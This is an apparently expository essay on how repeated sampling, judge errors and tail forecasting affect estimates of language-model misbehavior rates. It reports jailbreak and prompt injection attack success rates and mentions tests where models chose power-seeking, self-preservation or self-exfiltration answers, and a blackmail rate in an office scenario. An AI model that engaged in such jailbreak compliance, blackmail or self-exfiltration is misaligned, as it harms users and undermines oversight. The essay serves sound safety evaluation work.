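Biroli fitted his model and the beta model to up to 100 variations of each of 400 requests, then predicted the clean share at up to 10,000 variations. His forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the beta model's were off by a factor of 1.7 for one language model and just under 2 for the other. A log-normal shape therefore seems the better guess for these language models, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters and are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. For the smaller one, the two forecasts were equally good up to about 300 tries, so a tester extrapolating only slightly beyond the data has little reason to prefer either.

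Biroli objects that any finite test must end in an exponential regime. The average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponentials, and once k is large enough, only the hardest request matters. When he repeated the calculation with random subsets of the requests, smaller subsets became exponential at smaller k, as this explanation predicts. An exponential bend in a chart is therefore weak evidence that a model has a minimum rate across all possible requests, because a short list of requests could also produce it.

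The judge's errors can also create a minimum rate. If a judge wrongly flags some harmless answers in every scenario, the measured any-of-k rate approaches 100% as k grows, even for a perfectly safe model. One of Biroli's two judge models flagged 4.4% of answers, but people who checked a sample from one of the tested models considered only 14% of the flagged answers harmful. At those rates, about 3.8% of all answers are false alarms, which could produce an any-of-100 rate of up to 98% with no real misbehavior. His stricter judge flagged 0.3% of answers, and 79% of those flags were correct, but its false alarms alone could still produce an any-of-1,000 rate of up to 47%. Testers who report rates at large k can reduce this error by having a person check the flagged answers in each scenario until they confirm one case of misbehavior.

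## Can the choice of measure reverse a comparison?

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison even when two models face the same scenarios and the judge makes no mistakes. Models C and D are also invented, and each is tested on ten scenarios. Model C misbehaves half the time in one scenario and never in the other nine. Model D misbehaves 2% of the time in each of the ten. C's average rate is 5%, two and a half times D's, so C looks worse on a single try. The table gives the any-of-k rates.

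| Tries per scenario | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 63.6% |

The curves cross between five and six tries. C can never get above 10% because nine of its scenarios have a rate of zero, but D keeps rising toward 100%. A one-try comparison depends on the average rates, while a 50-try comparison depends mostly on how many scenarios have rates close to zero, so a model can do badly on one and well on the other.

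For some pairs of models, changing the measure can't reverse the comparison. If both models' within-scenario rates are sorted from highest to lowest and one model's rate is at least as high at every position, its any-of-k and all-of-k rates are also at least as high for every k, because 1-(1-p)^k and p^k both increase with p. C and D don't meet this condition, since C's rate is higher in the top position and D's is higher in the other nine. When the condition isn't met, a reversal is possible but not guaranteed.

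### One try against 392

Researchers sometimes compare a one-try rate with an any-of-k rate without saying so. Chouldechova and colleagues found several examples in research on *jailbreaks*, attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their new attack on a Llama 2 model, compared with 0.31 for an established attack, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

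The new attack generated eight responses to each request at each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge agreed. The established attack generated one response per request. So the new attack's 0.89 is close to an any-of-392 rate, while the established attack's 0.31 is a one-try rate. If every request had the same 0.56% chance of success on each try, 392 tries would be enough to reach 0.89.

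The established attack runs for 500 steps and produces a candidate prompt at each one. For a more even comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of those candidates and counting the requests for which at least one works.

They also tested Huang and colleagues' claim that the sampling settings made the model more vulnerable. Using the same 100 requests and two Llama 2 models, they drew 49 responses to each request at each setting. The one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature and with the other settings that let the model pick less likely tokens. A one-try rate of 0.2 is below the established attack's 0.31, so the ranking might have reversed if both attacks had had one try. This evidence is only suggestive because the two figures come from different experiments.

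The average stayed flat while the distribution changed. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them rose from a success rate of practically zero to a slightly higher one. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do, so the one-try rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. At a higher temperature, the 20 easy requests succeed 84% of the time and the 80 hard ones 4% of the time. The one-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is now 89%.

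### Asking again as a baseline

An attack can also look better than it is because the baseline gets fewer tries. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 tries per request. Their baseline, which sent each request unchanged, got only one try and succeeded on 31% of requests against Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in the study.

When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries at temperature 2.0, it succeeded on 83% of the 160 requests. The best attack in the original study scored 88% against this model, and most others scored below 60%. Much of the apparent advantage of the more sophisticated methods may therefore come from having more tries.

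The 83% is also a poor estimate of how unsafe Llama 2 is. The two teams used different judges, and very high temperatures tend to produce garbled text, which a judge can mistake for compliance. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied. Even with these problems, researchers still need to give the baseline as many tries as the attack.

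### Two attacks that changed places

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of tries in their benchmark and saw a ranking reverse. They compared eight attacks, including DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, and rewriting, which revises the request in several rounds. The table shows the results against Vicuna, a small open model.

| Rules | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
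| Original | 32%, with one response | 64%, with up to 25 responses |
| Revised | 66%, with five responses | 16%, with up to five responses |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind, only partly because it was allowed fewer responses. The original rules let it run five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the revised rules allowed only one search, so it lost four fresh starts as well as 20 responses. Even with five responses each, the two attacks don't use equal compute, because rewriting makes additional model calls to revise the request and check for refusals.

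Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment or claim statistical significance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Each percentage comes from 50 requests, so if the results for different requests are independent, the gap was about 3.4 standard errors under the original rules and 5.9 under the revised ones.

Feng and colleagues report a cleaner reversal, in which only the number of tries changes. The automated attacks they used to test SABER included ADV-LLM and text augmentation. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM was ahead on a single try, but text augmentation had overtaken it by 15 tries and led by 92.6% to 75.2% at 1,000 tries. The measured rates come from 10,000 runs per request, so chance explains little of the reversal on this set of requests.

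The beta distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted to the success rates show why the curves cross. They imply an average one-try rate of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for text augmentation. But ADV-LLM resembles model C in that, by my reading of the fitted curve, it would succeed more than 90% of the time on about 11% of requests and less than once in 1,000 tries on about 26%. Text augmentation reaches a 90% success rate on almost no requests, but its rate falls below one in 1,000 on only about 11% of them.

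The same two attacks kept their order against another model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the fitted distributions, ADV-LLM was far ahead on one try and still led at 1,000 tries, by 100% to 97.6%. So you can't predict from a reversal on one model whether the same two attacks will swap places on another.

### Requiring every verdict to be harmful

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, count a jailbreak prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict in all of k evaluations, so a higher k makes success harder. They tested four attacks on five open models, using two judge models. Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in each of 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For example, the rate for an attack called PAIR fell from 96% to 80%.

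This stricter measure changed the percentages but not the ranking of the attacks, though it could have changed both. Suppose one model always misbehaves in one scenario out of ten and never in the others, while a second misbehaves 20% of the time in every scenario. On one try, the first model looks better, at 10% against 20%. If misbehavior counts only when it occurs on all five tries, the first model looks far worse, at 10% against 0.03%.

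The drop in *The Great Pretender* is also weaker evidence about the models than it seems. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave the same success rates as requiring one. They conclude that random variation in the judge's verdicts caused the entire decline. With ten evaluations, one attack's success rate was 86% at a judge temperature of zero and 32% at 1.0. The ten-evaluation rate measures the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row, which is different from the chance that a model misbehaves ten times in a row.

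The rule for accepting prompts into the test set also affected the success rate. When a prompt had to pass ten evaluations to get in, instead of one, the success rate in the later ten-evaluation test was 12 to 30 percentage points higher. Two papers could therefore report very different rates for the same attack because one filtered its prompts more strictly.

### Reversals that could be noise

The system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both the per-sample rate and the number of affected scenarios, so reversals are easy to find. The table shows three cases from the July prompt injection tests in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. *Probes* are an additional safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

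| Test and model | Change | Successful attempts | Scenarios affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | Thinking turned off | 7.14% to 6.21% | 7 to 9 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 with thinking | Probes added | 7.14% to 5.11% | 7 to 8 of 14 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 with thinking | Probes added | 0.45% to 0.41% | 8 to 11 of 40 |

Turning thinking off for Opus 4.8 reduced the number of successful attempts from 200 to 174 out of 2,800. If attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The attacker adapts between attempts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The number of affected scenarios is also unstable, because a scenario counts after a single success in 200 attempts. A scenario with a true success rate of 0.35% has an even chance of being counted, and a handful of such scenarios could easily move the total from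 seven to nine. These figures are weak evidence that thinking affects the two measures differently.

(The labeling error that Anthropic corrected in September involved its newest models, and presumably not Opus 4.8. That model's coding results with and without thinking were 7.03% and 17.44%, too far apart to be repeats of the same test.)

For Mythos 5, successes fell from 36 to 33 out of 8,000 attempts with probes, which is no real difference. The number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11, a seemingly larger change that is most likely due to several scenarios having very low success rates, so that which of them show a success varies by chance. Probes are meant to block attacks and have no obvious way to make a safe scenario vulnerable. Anthropic gives the same explanation for a smaller oddity in the computer-use results, where Opus 5 had one more successful attempt with probes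 than without.

Adding probes to Opus 4.8 in the computer-use test is the most informative of the three cases. The number of successful attempts fell from 200 to 143, a drop of about three standard errors if attempts are independent, so the improvement is probably real. The scenario counts alone don't show this improvement, because one more scenario was affected, though that could come from a single lucky attempt. The figures are consistent with a safeguard that makes attacks less likely to work but rarely makes a scenario completely safe.

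Changing the measure does not reverse larger differences between models. For example, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on both measures in coding, computer use and browser use, with and without thinking.

### Judge errors add up

A judge's false alarms accumulate as k grows. If a judge wrongly flags only 1% of harmless samples, and its errors are independent, 63% of harmless scenarios will have at least one flag within 100 tries.

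The judge's false positives alone can reverse a comparison when the measure is whether a model misbehaves at least once in k tries. Suppose one model always misbehaves in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, and the judge grades it perfectly. Another model never misbehaves, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. With one try per scenario, the first model scores 20% and the harmless one scores 1%. With 100 tries, the first model still scores 20%, but the harmless one scores 63%.

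Missed cases have the opposite pattern. A judge that catches only half of bad samples, at random, will still catch at least one of ten bad samples 99.9% of the time, so misses matter less for an any-of-k rate as k grows. Misses add up for an all-of-k rate. A judge that catches 90% of bad samples will flag all ten of ten bad samples only 35% of the time.

Real errors are often correlated. A judge might misread every harmless answer to one request and none of the answers to the others. Then more tries would add few new false alarms, but the one-try rate would already be too high.

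The 50% success rate given earlier for repeating unchanged requests to Llama 2 came from a model judge. Nguyen and colleagues also judged the answers in three other ways.

| Method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Model judge | 50% |
| Manual inspection | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. Some answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. With 100 answers per request, every request had at least one answer that passed. The manual figure is informal and relies on one author's idea of success, but it agreed closely with the model judge on the cases the judge had flagged.

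The choice of judge also changed the ranking of attacks in their main benchmark. Of eight attacks, one based on translation ranked first under keyword matching, with a 96.0% success rate across the three models, and last under the model judge, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

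The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet under a ChatGPT judge.

Using the same judge for both models doesn't solve this, because its error rates can differ between them. For a true per-sample rate r, the expected measured rate is:

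```
measured rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 - r)
```

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad samples that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless samples that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's samples correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The formula gives these results if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model's answers, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second's. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge treats two models alike.

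### How to make a comparison fair

The easiest fix is to give both sides, including the baseline for an attack, the same number of tries and the same rule for counting success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unchanged request once, and also as many times as the attack was allowed, so that readers can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of asking again. They also recommend recording the extra model calls and computation each attack uses, because attacks with the same number of responses can differ greatly in both.

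Comparing two sides at the same k shows only which has the higher rate at that k. Testers who have recorded 50 samples per scenario can estimate the any-of-k rate for every k from 1 to 50 without running more samples. Publishing all these estimates lets readers see whether the order changes and at which k.

Re-judging the flagged samples, as suggested earlier for large k, takes little work. If 100 harmless scenarios have 100 samples each, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 of the 10,000 samples, few enough for a person to read. If the second check wrongly confirms only 1% of those flags, the share of scenarios with at least one flag falls from 63% to about 1%. Without a second check, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be around one in 2,000 to keep that share below 5%.

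The second check has to make different mistakes from the original judge. Another model with similar training may misread the same answers, and a judge at temperature zero will usually repeat its verdict. Requiring ten harmful verdicts from one judge, as Monteuuis and colleagues do, removes many random false alarms but also discards real cases that the judge finds borderline. Re-judging flagged samples can't recover missed cases, so testers should also read a random selection of those the judge passed.

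If people label some samples from each model, testers can estimate the judge's error rates and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

```
r = (measured rate - FPR) / (TPR - FPR)
```

In the example with measured rates of 46% and 60%, this correctly gives 50% for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and each attack, which would give readers the numbers they need to make this correction. The correction works for per-sample rates, but any-of-k rates are harder to correct because the result depends on how the judge's errors vary between scenarios.

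Testers also need to know whether an observed crossing would hold up with other scenarios of the same kind. They can check this with a *bootstrap*, drawing a new set of scenarios at random from the ones they tested, allowing repeats, and recalculating both curves. After a few thousand redraws, they count how often each model has the lower rate at each k. They should use the same redrawn scenarios for both models, so that a hard set doesn't count against only one of them.

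About 35% of the redrawn sets would leave out model C's only bad scenario, and in those sets C would look better than model D even on a single try. At 50 tries, D would look worse than C in practically every set. Ten scenarios are therefore enough to show that D is worse over 50 tries, but too few to show that C is worse on a single try.

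## What can be said about misbehavior too rare to appear in the test?

Misbehavior can be rare because the model seldom misbehaves in any given scenario, or because the scenarios that trigger it seldom come up. Testers can detect misbehavior that is rare within a scenario by taking more samples of the scenarios they already have, but they need more scenarios to find a rare trigger.

Two more invented models, E and F, each misbehave in one run out of 10,000 on average. Model E misbehaves in 0.01% of runs in every scenario. Model F always misbehaves in one scenario out of 10,000 and never in the others. The table shows the chance that a test with 30,000 runs catches at least one case, if the testers choose the scenarios at random.

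| Scenarios × runs | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 × 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 × 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1 × 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |

Repeating scenarios works as well as running new ones for finding E's misbehavior, but it is useless for finding F's. This is the same trade-off between breadth and depth, but choosing wrongly matters much more here. Running 30,000 scenarios once each will probably catch either model's misbehavior, and rerunning the scenario where it appeared will then show which kind of rare misbehavior it is.

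Rare triggers matter because deployed models meet far more situations than any test contains. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred.

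### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model shows no misbehavior in m independent samples of one scenario. If its within-scenario rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1-p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

```
(1-p)^m = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3. The upper bound is about 3% after 100 clean samples, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. These are 95% confidence bounds, meaning that any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/m.

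Bounds like these still allow many bad runs in real use. A clean test with 3,000 runs is compatible with 1,000 bad runs in a million, and showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. If the judge catches only half of the bad samples, the bound doubles to 6/m.

The bound also applies only to what the testers sampled. After 300 samples of one scenario without misbehavior, the rate in that scenario is probably below 1%, but the rate in any other scenario could be 100%. For example, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was about zero in one version of Anthropic's office test and 80% in another.

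If the testers instead run 300 randomly drawn scenarios once each and see no misbehavior, the 1% bound applies to the average rate over the population the scenarios came from. If they draw only ten scenarios and run each 300 times, again with no misbehavior, the model could still misbehave every time in up to 26% of that population, because ten random draws would miss all of those scenarios 5% of the time.

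### From measured queries to a forecast

The bound treats every clean sample alike, but a query on which the model came close to misbehaving is more worrying than one on which misbehavior was never likely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use how close the model came to predict future failures. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the query produces the behavior. This is the within-scenario rate p_i, with each query as one scenario.

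For most of their misuse tests, they estimated this probability from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers. They chose one sentence containing harmful information and calculated how likely the model was to write exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure probabilities far too small to see by sampling. But it leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so it understates the real risk.

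A second version measures the probability of a revealing keyword given the preceding part of the sentence. The probabilities are higher, but they apply to an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. The third version, which is the most realistic and takes the most computation, samples many full answers to each query and counts how many contain the keyword.

Jones and colleagues then define three measures of risk for n queries:

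- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- The *behavior frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. It is a scenario share with a cutoff on the rate itself.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer if each query is run once, or 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)...(1-p_n).

These measures can rank risks differently. Suppose one of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 30% and the other 999 have 0.01% each. The worst-query risk is 30%, the behavior frequency above a threshold of 10% is 0.1%, and the aggregate risk is 37%. If all 1,000 queries have a probability of 0.1% instead, the worst-query risk falls to 0.1% and the behavior frequency to zero, but the aggregate risk rises to 63%. In their tests, Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query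 was likely to produce the behavior.

### Extending the upper tail

All three measures depend heavily on the riskiest queries, and a small test probably contains none of the riskiest queries that the model will meet in use. The forecast therefore has to extend the top end of the distribution. It first converts each probability into a score, then assumes that the scores of the riskiest queries follow a straight line:

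```
score = -log(-log p)
log(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b
```

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest the top 1 in 100. Extending the fitted line gives a score for the top 1 in 100,000, which converts back into a probability.

The line means that each time the queries become ten times rarer, the logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same proportion. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a quarter at each step.

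| Share of queries | log10 of elicitation probability | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | -4 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | -3 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | -2.25 | 0.56% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | -1.69 | 2.1% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | -1.27 | 5.4% |

The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is 2.1%. Reading the same line in the other direction gives the behavior frequency. About one query in 26,000 would have an elicitation probability above 1%. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n random probabilities. They use the measured distribution for ordinary queries and the line for the riskiest ones.

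The reason to expect a straight line is *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums and minimums. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three known families as the number of draws grows. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this scale. There is no proof that a model's scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, so the main evidence for the method is how well it predicts.

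The forecast assumes every new query is a new scenario, so it depends most on the riskiest scenarios. SABER and the beta model instead predict what happens when someone keeps trying the same scenarios, and those predictions depend on the safest ones.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They split the queries into small evaluation sets and much larger "deployment" sets, used the small sets to forecast the risk in the large ones, and compared the forecasts with the measured risk. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

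Forecasts of the worst-query risk for 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of set sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 1,000.

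They compared it with a *log-normal* forecast, which assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's center and width from all the queries in the test. The forecast for the riskiest queries therefore depends mostly on the ordinary ones. This result doesn't conflict with Biroli's greater success with a log-normal model, because he assumed that the logarithm of p itself follows a bell curve and used the model to predict repeated tries. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 is a factor of ten.

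| Forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk, single questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk, sets of ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The two forecasts differ most on behavior frequency, where a modest underestimate of the highest probabilities becomes a huge underestimate of how many queries exceed the threshold. The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk in the misuse tests was also too low less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

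A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used the realistic version of the elicitation probability, with at least 100 sampled answers to each of 10,000 queries. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three. This is a good result, but the experiment only tested deployment sets of up to 10,000 queries.

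### Power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration

The rows on misaligned choices come from multiple-choice questions with two options, one of them misaligned. One question asks whether the model would prefer to analyze data on a government agency's existing policies or create new policies for it, and choosing to create policies counts as power-seeking. There were 41 questions on power-seeking, 33 on self-preservation (avoiding being shut down) and 33 on self-exfiltration (copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere).

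The experiment varied the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, business and medicine, and then answered the questions under each one. The elicitation probability was the probability that it chose the misaligned answer. A forecast could therefore use only a few hundred system prompts to estimate the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 ordinary-looking ones.

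Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports an average error in these probabilities of 0.05 for the straight-line method and 0.12 for the simpler log-normal method. These averages include questions on which some system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On questions where no prompt had done so, which are the ones a developer would need a forecast for, the errors were 0.14 for the straight line and 0.18 for the log-normal. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well, with errors of 0.07 and 0.06 respectively.

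So the straight line has a clear advantage for behavior frequency and a smaller, less consistent one for the worst query. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions might not reflect what it does in open-ended situations. For example, a model that picks the power-seeking option in such a question won't necessarily seek power when it has tools and a task.

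### Measuring a rate that sampling can't see

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every query, and sampling full answers is a slow way to estimate very small ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling* to reduce the cost. They make an unsafe version of the model, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

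```
estimated rate = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) ×
  (probability under original model / probability under unsafe version)
```

Suppose the unsafe version writes a particular harmful answer in 1% of runs and the original model writes it in one run in a million. Each time the unsafe version writes that answer, it counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is right on average for any unsafe version that can produce every answer the original can, but it is very noisy if the two models behave too differently.

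Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. To keep it close to the original, they blend the two models' token probabilities and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens of an answer. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers usually can't use it on commercial models.

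Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they measure a series of blends between it and the original. They find the blends that comply with a harmful request fairly often, then extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method identified requests the model would eventually comply with as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and it beat importance sampling. The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they warn that it may not be in other settings.

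Estimating how often a rare failure occurs doesn't always require an unsafe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly direct more of their sampling to partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure.

All three methods greatly reduce the work of measuring a low rate in a scenario that the testers already have, but they do not find new scenarios.

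### A reworded query is a new scenario

Even a very precise rate for one query can be a poor guide to the rate for the same request in slightly different words. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording.

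The smallest of these estimates are hard to check, but ordinary sampling confirmed the overall pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the requests as originally worded. That share rose to 61% when the researchers used the worst of 25 rewordings of each request. A typical rewording would have had a smaller effect, but a slight change in phrasing could still produce a very different rate from the one in the test report.

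The 309 requests with 25 rewordings each gave 7,725 queries. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of them to an evaluation set and tried to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. If F is the fraction of evaluation queries with a rate no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is:

```
chance that the worst of n queries exceeds the threshold = 1 - F^n
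```

For example, if 1% of the evaluation queries exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. The predictions closely matched the results on held-out queries.

This was an easier test than the phrase "unseen queries" suggests, because the random split left rewordings of practically every deployment request in the evaluation set. The formula also uses the measured distribution without extending its tail, so for any threshold above the highest rate in the evaluation set, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however many queries follow. The experiment supports using a sample of queries to predict results for more queries of the same kind, but it doesn't test whether anyone can predict risks higher than those already measured.

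The two approaches could be combined by using better estimates for single queries as inputs to the straight-line forecast, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

### Do models that look alike separate at greater depth?

If low within-scenario rates are common, two models could look equally safe in a shallow test but differ greatly when testers repeat each prompt many times. Broadwater developed *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* to look for such differences. The name comes from engineering, where testers run a device under heat or vibration to make it fail sooner. For a language model, the stress is repeating the same prompts many times, sometimes at higher sampling temperatures.

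He gave the same 90 prompts to four models, first with three samples per prompt and then with up to 100. With three samples, GPT-OSS-20B had a safety score of 0.989 and Gemma 3N had 0.978, where 1 is perfect. With 100 samples, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. He concludes that tests with few samples per prompt can hide large differences in reliability.

Greater sampling depth can't fully explain this result, because more samples make an average rate more precise but don't tend to raise it. The two measures also score failures differently, since the safety score gives half credit when a model neither refuses nor gives harmful help. But Gemma's score of 0.978 still implies a failure rate of at most 4.4%, which is the rate if every failure earned half credit. The gap between 4.4% and 19.5% is too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

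A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports that three of the four models failed in about 7% to 11% of the shallow samples and the fourth in about 32%. Three samples per prompt were therefore enough to make one model stand out, although the paper describes the models as performing similarly with three samples or fewer.

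As expected, the share of prompts that looked perfectly safe did fall for all four models as the number of samples per prompt grew. Broadwater found that failure rates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That finding is useful for planning a test, but 50 samples are far too few to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 samples.

Angell and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models can look similar when tested with one answer per request but differ when tested with many. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and counted how many requests drew at least one harmful answer. They did this first with one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token, and then with 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0.

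| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on a single answer, but over 10,000 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one flag ranged from 18% to 74%. Some of the rise could come from the judge's false alarms, which add up over that many answers. But if the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers was the same for every request, it was at most about one in 50,000, because a higher rate would have flagged more than the observed 17.9% of requests. Most of the difference between the models is therefore real, unless the judge made many more mistakes on the Llama and Qwen answers.

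### When the test queries don't resemble real use

The main objection to all these forecasts is that they predict only what happens with more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not study distribution shifts between evaluation and deployment queries". Their evaluation and deployment sets were random parts of the same collection. They note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using it in new settings. They hope that past queries will be representative of future ones for many risks, and suggest building test sets from previous use or a small trial release.

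Pernice and Aranguri make the related criticism that each point on the straight line is a different prompt, so the line may describe how harmfulness varies within a particular set of prompts more than it describes the model. A set written by one model from one template could have an unusually regular tail.

Even a fair sample of real use can miss a rare kind of query entirely. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a type that makes the model misbehave half the time. A test of 900 queries has a 9% chance of including at least one of them, but 90,000 queries in real use would include about nine. If the test includes none, the straight line describes only the other queries, and the forecast is likely to be much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that if a model's behavior on common inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common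 inputs can solve this problem.

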